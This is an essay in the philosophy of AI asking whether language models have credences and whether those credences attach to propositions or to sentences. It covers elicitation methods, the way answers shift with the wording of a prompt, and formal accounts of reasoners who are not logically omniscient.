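# Do Language Models Have Credences in Sentences? What Sensitivity to Wording Shows About Machine Belief

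## Strings, credences and contents

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for each item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Researchers who test them often want to know how confident a model is in an answer as well as whether the answer is right, and they describe the results in terms of belief, saying for example that the model is 75% sure of an answer. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence. It is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that something is true and 0 is certainty that it is false.

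The number a researcher gets from a model can change when the researcher rewords the question without changing its meaning. It is therefore unclear whether the supposed belief is about a state of the world, which stays the same however anyone describes it, or about a sentence. The number may also not measure a belief at all.

### Tokens and strings

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights on trillions of words of text and code so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. Posttraining then tunes the network on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The network still outputs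 next-token probabilities after posttraining, but they reflect the raters' preferences as well as which tokens usually follow which in ordinary text.

A single next-token probability covers one step. The probability of a longer stretch of text, its string probability, comes from multiplying the steps together, each one conditional on everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability. For a reply of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to a prompt $s$:

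$$P(t_1 \dots t_n \mid s) = P(t_1 \mid s) \times P(t_2 \mid s, t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_n \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Suppose the prompt is "Who directed Fight Club?" and each word is one token. A model might assign "David" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, and "Fincher" 0.95 after "David". The reply "David Fincher" then has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The same model could also reply "The director was David Fincher". If the five tokens have probabilities 0.04, 0.5, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99, the probability of that reply is about 0.009. Both replies give the same information about the film, but the shorter one is about ninety times as probable. Length alone accounts for much of the difference. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a fifty-word sequence in which each word has a probability of 0.8. The whole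 sequence has a probability of about 0.000014.

The probability that a text continues in a certain way is different from the probability that a claim is true. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that a string's probability depends on how likely people are to express a given message and how likely they are to put it in those words, with or without a grammatical error. A good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store" because people write about some man or other far more often than about someone named Cordelia. This difference in probability is not evidence about who went to the store. The likelihood of a message can even outweigh grammar. GPT-2, an early model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", which fits the fact that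 people seldom write about several moons.

String probabilities also differ from the probabilities of claims in their formal properties. The claim that it will rain or snow is at least as probable as the claim that it will rain, since the first is true whenever the second is. But a text that begins "It will rain or snow" also begins "It will rain", so by the chain rule the longer opening cannot be more probable. Nor do the string probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, because the text could have contained something else.

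All this shows that nobody can read a model's credence directly off the probability of a sentence, but it doesn't show that the model has no credences. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring, from the fact that pretraining rewards next-token prediction, that predicting tokens is all a model does. They call this the redescription fallacy. A training objective shapes a system but doesn't fully describe what the system ends up doing. A model could have something like an internal degree of belief and use it to choose words.

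### Three ways of getting a number

Researchers therefore use less direct methods. An elicitation is the prompt and procedure they use to obtain a probability. Keeling and Street sort the common elicitations into three groups.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. A researcher enters "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model replies "75%", and the researcher records 0.75. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows a model its own full answer and asks for a score from 0 to 100, while *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for only a number between 0.0 and 1.0 and discards replies that its software cannot read as a number.

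Another method is to run the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears. The answers can differ because a model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. If "David Fincher" comes back in 95 of 100 runs of "Who directed Fight Club?", the researcher infers a confidence of about 95%. To count this way, the researcher has to decide which replies give the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which puts two answers in one class when each entails the other, pools the probability within each class, and measures how widely the answers spread across the classes. "David Fincher" and "It was Fincher" then count together. This removes the effect of wording from the answers but doesn't test the effect of rewording the question, which is the same in every run.

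The last method uses the model's token probabilities instead of its reply. The researcher gives the prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability of "True" as the next token. The researcher must again choose how to turn the output into a credence. Suppose "True" gets 0.6, "False" gets 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is spread over other tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the probability of the "True" option as it stands, which would be 0.6. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* divides it by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which gives 0.75. The same output therefore yields two candidate credences even when the wording of the question stays the same.

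Counting and reading probabilities are closely related. For one-token answers, the share of runs that give an answer approaches that token's probability as the runs pile up. It does so only for a given temperature, a setting with which the user flattens or sharpens the lottery. The model first computes a raw score $x_k$ for each token, and the probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

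where $T$ is the temperature. If "Yes" and "No" are the only live options and stand at 0.8 and 0.2 when $T = 1$, then "Yes" rises to about 0.94 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to about 0.67 at $T = 2$. The weights of the network are identical in all three cases. Keeling and Street suggest $T = 1$ as the least arbitrary choice, since that is typically the value in training.

No method is known to be the best, because the comparisons conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews several comparisons of how well calibrated the numbers are. Numbers are well calibrated when, for example, about 80% of the claims given 80% turn out to be true. One earlier team found stated confidence better than probabilities estimated from sampled answers, another found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third preferred agreement among repeated answers. A different way of measuring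 can reverse the ranking, even when the answers stay the same. Calibration concerns only how well the numbers match how often claims are true, so a well-calibrated number need not be anybody's degree of belief.

### Credence and the axioms

To treat any of these numbers as a credence is to bring in a theory with definite requirements. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out, one begins with a set $\Omega$ of possibilities, of which exactly one is actual. A claim corresponds to a subset of $\Omega$, namely the possibilities in which it is true. A credence function $Cr$ assigns numbers to these subsets, and it is coherent when it satisfies the axioms of probability:

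- $Cr(A) \geq 0$ for every $A$ (non-negativity);
- $Cr(\Omega) = 1$ (normalization);
- $Cr(A \cup B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B)$ whenever $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true (additivity).

With finitely many possibilities, the credence in a claim is just the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds.

There are four possibilities for whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and whether Brad Pitt starred in it. Suppose someone's credences are 0.7 that both are true, 0.1 that only the claim about Fincher is, 0.15 that only the claim about Pitt is, and 0.05 that neither is. "Fincher directed it" is true in the first two possibilities, so it gets 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. "Either Fincher directed it and Pitt starred in it, or Fincher directed it and Pitt did not star in it" is true in the same two possibilities, so it also gets 0.8. In general, logically equivalent sentences are true in the same possibilities,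 so they pick out the same subset of $\Omega$. The credence function assigns one value to each subset, so these sentences get the same credence however they are worded.

Even if credences are assigned directly to sentences, logically equivalent sentences must get the same credence as long as the usual axioms apply. Those axioms give every logical truth credence 1 and make the credence in a disjunction of incompatible sentences the sum of their credences. If $A$ and $B$ are equivalent, then $A$ and not-$B$ are incompatible and their disjunction is a logical truth, so $Cr(A) + Cr(\text{not-}B) = 1$. But $Cr(B) + Cr(\text{not-}B) = 1$ as well, so $Cr(A) = Cr(B)$. A theory that allows equivalent sentences to have different credences therefore has to weaken the axioms. This is less extreme than it may sound because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, the usual axioms also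 require credence 1 in every logical truth, however complicated, and no human being meets that requirement.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test language models for the corresponding property, which they call extensionality: an event should receive the same probability however it is described. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027. When they asked in a separate chat whether the death toll would "reach four figures" by then, its answer was 10%. Two other models gave 20% for the first wording and 10% for the second.

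A gambler could exploit such a gap. Suppose each bet pays one dollar if the deaths reach 1,000. The gambler buys a bet from the model at 3 cents, using the first wording, and sells it one at 10 cents, using the second. Whatever happens between India and Pakistan, the two payouts cancel and the model loses 7 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and philosophers have long taken vulnerability to one as a sign of incoherence. Filbry and colleagues, however, treat extensionality as a precondition of coherence, because if probabilities attach to descriptions, there is no function on events for the axioms to constrain. There is therefore room to disagree about whether a pair like 3% and 10% shows that a system has bad credences about an event or that its numbers were never about the event.

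### What a credence could be about

The content of a credence is what someone believes to some degree. In the mathematics above, contents are sets of possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls this the received view, and adds that the situations need only settle whatever matters in the context, not the complete history of the universe. Contents of this kind are coarse-grained, in that all logically equivalent sentences have the same content.

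Many philosophers find this too coarse for belief. They want hyperintensional contents, which can differ between claims that are true in exactly the same situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job applicant who hears that she has either a 40% chance of succeeding or a 60% chance of failing. The two statements must have the same truth value, yet people respond to them differently.

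One way to draw finer distinctions is to give contents parts. Soames (2014), in *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can't be Correct*, traces such structured propositions to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell and counts them, with sets of possible worlds, as the two leading traditional conceptions. Russell's followers take the parts to be the objects and properties that a claim is about, while Frege takes them to be senses, or ways of thinking about those objects. The difference matters when one thing has two names. Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, discusses a scholar who is certain that the pseudonymous letter-writer Wanda Tinasky is Tinasky, but gives only even odds that she is the poet Tom Hawkins. If Tinasky was Hawkins, both claims have the same content on the Russellian view, so the scholar's two credences cannot both be credences in that content. Chalmers,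 in *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence*, instead proposes sets of epistemically possible scenarios, which are roughly ways the world might be for all one can tell by reasoning alone.

Sententialism goes furthest and assigns credences to sentences, either in a public language such as English or in an inner language of thought. "Fincher directed it" and "It is not the case that Fincher did not direct it" are different sentences, so a believer who hasn't noticed that they are equivalent can have a higher credence in one than in the other.

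### One film, two questions

Keeling and Street supply a pair of prompts that brings the issue down to its smallest size:

- "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?"
- "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

Models sometimes give different output probabilities for equivalent prompts like these. Suppose that "Yes" gets 0.92 after the shorter question and 0.85 after the longer one. The two questions have the same answer in every possible situation, so on a coarse-grained account of content they share a single object of credence. A finer-grained account can distinguish them because only the longer question mentions truth, but it is hard to see why that should make anyone less confident. Both questions use the same names, and the inference from one to the other is about as short as an inference can be.

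Chalmers first attaches credences to a speaker's assertions, using the bets the speaker would accept, and only then asks which propositions the credences concern. The same precaution is useful here. We can treat 0.92 and 0.85 first as facts about two prompts, and then ask what we can infer from them about belief, a question that has several answers.

Keeling and Street think it plausible, though unproven, that models have credences. They doubt that we can infer those credences from responses to prompts, because they see no satisfactory bridge principle, meaning a rule for deriving a model's credences from its output probabilities. On a stronger form of this view, 0.92 and 0.85 are not degrees of belief in anything. A sententialist can accept both numbers as credences in two different sentences, in which case the model has not contradicted itself. Someone who accepts both numbers as credences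 but keeps coarse-grained content has to say that the model is incoherent about one simple matter. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) take a similar approach in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They collect models' forecasts of events in stock-return data and measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could lock in against them.

On a more charitable reading, the model has one degree of belief, and each prompt elicits it with a different error. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) defends a version of this reading. Across differently framed decision tasks, the models' choices varied systematically, in a way that a single underlying quantity could explain, even where a model's choices did not fit the probability it stated and the decision rule in its instructions. Such a quantity is a latent belief, which researchers infer from many answers rather than observe directly. If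 one latent belief underlies the answers to the two questions about Fincher, it need not equal either 0.92 or 0.85.

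## The view that output probabilities are not credences

### One answer, several strings

Doubts about whether a model's output probabilities measure its confidence arose partly from a problem with scoring multiple-choice tests. Researchers often count the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, instead of using the text it writes. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argued that this method underestimates models because strings that can name the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", split the probability between them.

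Suppose a model is asked "What do most office workers write their reports on?" and the listed answers are "PC" and "phone". It gives "computer" a probability of 0.45, "phone" 0.25 and "PC" 0.15, and spreads the remaining 0.15 over other strings. "Computer" and "PC" refer to the same thing here and have a combined probability of 0.60, but "computer" is not on the list, so "phone" ranks first. Holtzman and colleagues describe the same effect in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Asked which North American nation has the most people, it ranked "USA" above "Canada", but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

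Their correction divides the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a stock phrase $x_{\text{domain}}$, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

If "PC" has a probability of 0.001 after the stock phrase and "phone" has 0.005, their scores are 150 and 50, so "PC" now has the higher score. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on one set of elementary science questions from 33% to 58%, but lowered it on another from 74% to 63%. A score of 150 cannot be a degree of belief, even if it helps in choosing answers. It measures how much the question raises the probability of a string, not how confident the model is in the answer.

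Another remedy is to get the model to use the listed strings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, did this by showing the answers in the prompt, along with a few solved examples. They also worked out when competition between strings can change which answer wins. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In the office example, 0.60 lies outside the list and the gap between the listed answers is only 0.10, so synonyms can change the result.

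When the prompt included one solved example and listed the possible answers with letters, all six models put close to 100% of their probability on the listed answers. Accuracy did not always rise with this total. On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, the rank correlation between the total and accuracy across prompts was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, and −0.84 for OPT 30B, which was trained only to predict text. All six models are now old, and current chatbots resemble FLAN-T5 more than OPT.

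In the same experiments, Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the MMLU answers without the question. This raised the total probability on those answers from about zero to 67% on average, while accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 percentage points, but accuracy by about 12. The probability a string gets therefore depends heavily on whether the model has picked up the expected form of the reply, which has little to do with its confidence about the subject.

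### Three bridge principles

Yes-or-no questions avoid some of this trouble, since there are fewer ways to answer them. Keeling and Street consider three bridge principles for such questions, each of which repairs a fault in the one before. Let $s_X$ be a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny a claim $X$. The simple principle equates the credence with the probability of one token:

$$cr(X) = P(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

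This fails because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm $X$. The additive principle therefore collects all tokens that mean the same as "Yes" into a class $C_{\text{Yes}}$ and adds up their probabilities:

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} P(t \mid s_X)$$

But models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens. Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke". The totals for affirmation and denial therefore fall short of 1, whereas a coherent believer's credences in $X$ and its negation do not. The normalised principle removes the gap by counting only affirmations and denials:

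$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} P(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} P(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in C_{\text{No}}} P(t \mid s_X)}$$

"Triangle" is left out because it expresses no attitude towards $X$. "Probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" do express attitudes, so they can't be left out for the same reason. Including them means combining two scales, the probability of a reply and the confidence that the reply expresses. Keeling and Street ask what single number should come from a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably".

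Averaging a model's answers, weighted by their probabilities, can hide the difference between moderate confidence and inconsistency. Suppose "Yes" counts as 1, "No" as 0 and "probably" as, say, 0.75. If "No" has the remaining 18%, the average is 0.79. But a model that always answers "probably" gets 0.75, and so does one that answers "Yes" three times out of four and "No" otherwise. The first looks moderately confident, while the second might have no settled view or be sure of something different each time.

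Keeling and Street's last objection applies even to a principle that solves all these problems. Any such principle bases a credence on the model's output after a particular prompt, but equivalent prompts can produce different outputs, like the 0.92 and 0.85 for the two questions about Fincher. Using only one of these questions would be arbitrary, and using both would assign two credences to one claim.

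Differences between paraphrased prompts are harder to handle than synonyms of "Yes". The probabilities of "Yes" and "sure" after the same prompt can be added because they are shares of one total, but adding probabilities from different prompts can give a sum above 1, as 0.92 and 0.85 do. A researcher could average them instead, but would have to choose which prompts to include and how to weight them. The list has no natural end, since it could include passive sentences, double negations and translations into every language the model can read. Equal weights would make the credence depend on which paraphrases the researcher happened to think of. If each wording were weighted by how often people use it, the model's credence about Fincher would change with English usage, even if the model stayed the same.

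Keeling and Street allow that some way of pooling probabilities over prompts might work, but they want an independent reason to think the pooled number would track the model's credence. They take credences to be real mental states that help cause behaviour, and an average over prompts need not correspond to any such state.

The objection does not show that models lack credences. People's answers to surveys also shift with the wording, and we seldom conclude that they have no opinions. But with people we can usually look at what else they say and do, while a bridge principle is supposed to derive the credence from one set of output probabilities. How much the arbitrariness matters also depends on how much the results differ between prompts. For many purposes it makes little difference whether the credence is 0.92 or 0.85. But if one prompt gives 0.7 and another 0.5, the choice of prompt determines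 whether the model counts as having any opinion.

### Assent and dissent

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a rule of this kind can work. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, a paper they revised in November 2025, define a model's credence by its tendency to assent. They always use the question "Is it the case that $p$?". Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all replies that assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and $ds(p)$ the total for all replies that dissent. Then

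$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

In practice, they suggest, one can approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no".

Hofweber and colleagues use nearly the same formula as the normalised principle, but they answer the objection about hedged replies by leaving out replies that comment on the model's own confidence. A speaker should say "I am certain" only when their credence is very high, and researchers can check whether a model meets this standard only if they measure its credence without using the comment. "I am quite sure that $p$" might therefore be split into "$p$" and "I am quite sure of it", with only "$p$" counting as assent.

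This works less well for "probably not", which contains no plain denial to separate out. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.10 to "Yes", 0.05 to "No" and 0.85 to "Probably not". The definition ignores the hedged reply and gives the claim a credence of 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67, even though the model has an 85% chance of replying that the claim is unlikely. The definition would give the same credence if the hedged reply were "Probably".

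Hofweber and colleagues don't apply the definition to every model. In their view, a belief, unlike an act of imagination, is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are not beliefs, because their function is to match the training text, whether or not it is true. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give these states a new function, which makes beliefs possible. Whether such models must then be coherent is a further question. The definition also covers only what they call revealed belief, and does not work for a model that can lie.

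The definition requires a fixed question, so it rules out "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" as a way of asking. It does not say which sentence should take the place of $p$. Suppose a model's replies to two questions are as follows, with the remaining 0.20 going to replies that neither assent nor dissent:

| Question | Assent | Dissent | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that Fincher directed Fight Club? | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70 |
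| Is it the case that Fight Club was directed by Fincher? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 |

Hofweber and colleagues intend $p$ to be a proposition, but a prompt can contain only a sentence that expresses it. Here, two sentences that express the same proposition yield 0.70 and 0.50. A function must return one value for each input, so unless someone adds a rule for choosing among equivalent sentences, the formula defines a credence for each sentence but not for the proposition.

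Hofweber and colleagues discuss a similar mismatch. Their definition does not require a model to assent to not-$p$ exactly as strongly as it dissents from $p$, but they count a failure to do so as irrational. They can do this because $p$ and not-$p$ are different propositions, so each can have its own credence and we can criticise how the two fit together. The two sentences about Fincher give us two numbers for one proposition, so we would first have to know which number is the credence, or else allow a model to have two credences in the same proposition. The arbitrariness that Keeling and Street complain of in the choice of question now arises in the choice of sentence within the question.

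### Guessing and estimating

Another criticism applies even when every wording gives the same result. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the probability of a reply and the probability of an event would differ even in an ideal model. Their example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model's probability of producing the word "heads" might reflect any of three things.

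If the model continues ordinary text about a coin toss, the probability it assigns to "heads" should match how often people write "heads" in such texts, which may have little to do with the coin. Models tend to favour "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. Models that learned from text have also described bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

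If the prompt asks for a prediction about a coin with a 0.6 chance of landing heads, a model that always outputs "heads" will be right in 60% of cases. A model that outputs "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time will be right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. The best predictor therefore gives "heads" a probability of 1 rather than 0.6.

The number 0.6 appears only if the model reports it. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction because the model predicts a probability instead of an outcome.

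Wagner and Abend are mainly concerned with the probabilities of events, but their argument extends to credence. In their analysis, the output probability matches an event's probability if the speaker's belief about the event is correct and the speaker gives each answer with a probability equal to their credence in it. Someone trying to answer correctly has no reason to choose answers this way, since a speaker with a credence of 0.6 and one with a credence of 0.99 should both always say "Yes". Wagner and Abend therefore reject a common diagnosis of overconfidence in chatbots, in which researchers find that the probability of an answer is higher than the rate at which such answers are correct and treat this as a failure of calibration. On their account, there is no reason to expect the two numbers to be equal.

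This argument undermines the definition by assent and dissent. Hofweber and colleagues find it natural that "yes" becomes more probable as the model's confidence grows, other things being equal. But for an ideal predictor, the probability of "yes" is 1 whenever the credence is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. We could then learn little about belief from how much the probability of "yes" differs between two wordings. A shift in credence from 0.51 to 0.49 could change that probability from 1 to 0, while a shift from 0.95 to 0.55 would leave it unchanged.

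Actual models lie somewhere between these extremes. As Wagner and Abend explain, training by reward scores individual replies and so pushes all the probability towards the best one, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The resulting probabilities may still carry some information about confidence. A reply with probability 0.9 might usually reflect more confidence than one with probability 0.6, even if neither number is a credence. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is so, because the argument about ideal predictors cannot settle it.

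### Whether the outputs mean anything

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that "Yes" is an affirmative answer when a model produces it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning on an occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have them. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A human speaker's intention determines which, but nothing determines it when a model produces the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all expressions, since any string of letters could mean something else in some possible language, and a speaker's intentions are needed to tie it to one set of conventions.

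If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, no token is equivalent in meaning to "Yes", so there are no probabilities for the bridge principles to add up. They also say that if a model had beliefs, its beliefs would be about which tokens tend to occur together, since training consists in predicting tokens. A probability of 0.92 for "Yes" might then be a credence, but about text rather than about who directed a film.

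To explain why the outputs seem meaningful, Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare them to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. A reader can treat the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, and can do the same with a chatbot's answer. They call the result ersatz meaning, and accept that people can learn true things this way.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reply that meaning doesn't depend on such intentions even in human speech. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "rats" instead, and so say something false about rats. Stone and Stojnić conclude that which word someone has used depends on the process that selected it and on a causal history that links the word to its first use. In their view, a model's words have their ordinary meanings because the model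 acquires them from text that people wrote and selects them by a process of its own.

Stone and Stojnić also have the better account of how models handle ambiguity. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means an animal or a piece of equipment. That is true of the initial vector, but Stone and Stojnić point out that the network then computes further vectors that depend on the surrounding words. They cite research in which these vectors distinguish different senses of a word.

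Slips of the tongue support Stone and Stojnić's view less well than their comparison with a chess program does. A person who says "rats" by mistake still intends to speak English and to tell someone something, so the case doesn't show that words can have meaning without any communicative intention. The chess program's moves are chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess.

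Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the copier preserves the meaning of the original. To show that language models are different, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If its texts also had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so the outputs do not depend on what the words mean. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from a book in that language, so insensitivity to meaning can't be what deprives a model's outputs of meaning. A better reason to distinguish the two machines is that a copier reproduces a text somebody wrote, while a model composes new ones.

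If Stone and Stojnić are right, "Yes" means yes in a chatbot's reply, and researchers can sort replies into affirmations and denials. It does not follow that the chatbot affirms anything. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it produces the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain." An automatic sign at a railway station can display a true sentence about a delay without believing it. Researchers can infer a credence from the probability of "Yes" only if the word is connected to the system's own state, and an account of what words mean doesn't establish that connection.

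### Probabilities stated in words

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state probabilities. The paper became a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, where it is listed as *Position: Express Your Doubts*. The listing calls this method the only theoretically sound one, but the full text of May 2026 makes an exception for separately trained probability estimators.

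Stated probabilities avoid several of the objections. Probability can still be split among "60%", "0.6" and "sixty percent", but software can easily group these together. Hedged replies are no longer a problem, because the number expresses the uncertainty that "probably" would. Most importantly, guessing and estimating no longer conflict. If a coin has a 60% chance of heads, a model asked for that chance answers most accurately by saying "60%", not by naming the more likely side. Wagner and Abend admit that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated. They attribute this to gaps in the models' knowledge or reasoning, which further training can reduce, whereas they think token probabilities would remain the wrong quantity however good the model became.

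Keeling and Street raise a different difficulty, which is that a single "75%" cannot directly reveal a credence because the model picks its tokens at random. Repeated runs would help, but the spread of the answers depends partly on the user's sampling method. One common method, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold near zero makes the model give practically the same number every time, however widely its probabilities are spread. Keeling and Street suggest removing the cutoff, so that each token's chance of selection equals its output probability.

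Stating a probability also differs from having a credence. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish believing something with 99% credence from believing that its chance is 99%. Someone who has examined a biased coin may be certain that its chance of landing heads is 60%. The 60% is then part of what the person believes, and their credence in that belief is 100%. A model might likewise produce "60%" because it has information about a frequency, or because it imitates how a careful forecaster would answer. In either case, the number could be useful without measuring how strongly the model believes anything. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a chatbot's "Yes" is meaningless, its stated probabilities are meaningless too.

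The objection about equivalent prompts also applies to stated probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated probabilities of 3% and 10% for the same death toll in a conflict between India and Pakistan under two equivalent wordings, so anyone who wants a single credence from its answers still has to choose a wording.

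## The view that the credences attach to sentences

For a sententialist, Gemini's 3% and 10% can both be its credences, because "at least 1,000 deaths" and "reach four figures" belong to different sentences and the model can have a separate credence in each. One objection is that a rational believer could not do this, since the usual probability axioms give equivalent sentences the same value. But those axioms suit a reasoner who has already worked out all of logic, and philosophers and computer scientists have described in detail how a reasoner who hasn't could still be sensible.

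### Reasoners who have not noticed an equivalence

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, so the probability axioms require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain that the digit is a 7. But someone who hasn't computed the digit would more sensibly give a 7 a probability of about 10%.

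Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) revisits the Dutch book argument for the probability axioms, which concerns bets that lose in every possible situation. Hacking argues that a person can only be expected to avoid bets that lose in every situation they can't rule out. Someone who hasn't noticed that two sentences are equivalent can't rule out that one is true and the other false, so they aren't foolish to price bets on the two differently. On this view, a person has to give equivalent sentences equal credence only once they know the sentences are equivalent.

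Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, turned this idea into a formal model. He started from a puzzle about Einstein, who argued for his theory of gravity in 1915 by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the oddity for over half a century, so the observation itself could not raise anyone's confidence in the theory. Their confidence rose because they discovered that the theory entails the observation, and a reasoner who already knows all of logic can never make such a discovery.

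Garber's remedy is to define credences over a small language made for the problem at hand. Its basic sentences are a hypothesis $h$, a piece of evidence $e$, and "$h$ entails $e$", and the calculation treats each as an unanalysed whole. A possible situation is any way of marking the basic sentences true or false. "$h$ entails $e$" is false in some of these, so a coherent reasoner can give it a credence of, say, 0.6. Similarly, two equivalent sentences can get different credences if both are basic sentences of the small language.

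So that "entails" is more than a label, Garber adds a condition, where $A \vdash B$ stands for "$A$ entails $B$":

$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } A \vdash B) = 1$$

He proves that some probability function satisfies the condition and gives every sentence of the form $A \vdash B$ a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when $A$ is a tautology and $B$ is a contradiction.

The condition does limit how far apart two credences can be. It makes "$A$ entails $B$" incompatible with "$A$ but not $B$", so the credences in these two can add up to at most 1. And "$A$ but not $B$" has a credence of at least $cr(A) - cr(B)$. Therefore

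$$cr(A \vdash B) \leq 1 - (cr(A) - cr(B))$$

In the previous section's example, the active sentence about Fincher has a credence of 0.70 and the passive one 0.50. A reasoner with these credences can be at most 80% sure that the active sentence entails the passive. If a chatbot is certain that the two are equivalent, Garber's model does not justify the gap. His approach therefore helps a sententialist most when the equivalence is hard to see, which is not the case in most of the examples that make people doubt machine belief.

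Haim Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, also works with a limited stock of sentences. Whether two of them must have the same probability depends on what the reasoner can deduce with the available resources. A reasoner can thus have a definite credence that a particular very large number is prime and revise it after a little more calculation. Gaifman emphasises that these probabilities change with context because they are relative to the sentences and deductions under consideration.

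### Gaps that close in the limit

According to Garber, when a reasoner discovers that $h$ entails $e$, the new credence in any sentence should be the old credence in it conditional on "$h$ entails $e$". This rule does not settle what the credences should be before the discovery, when the reasoner at most suspects that the sentences are related. Garrabrant and colleagues address that problem with an imaginary stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's credence in the sentence on day $n$ is that day's share price. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps publishing theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader who computes its trades in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

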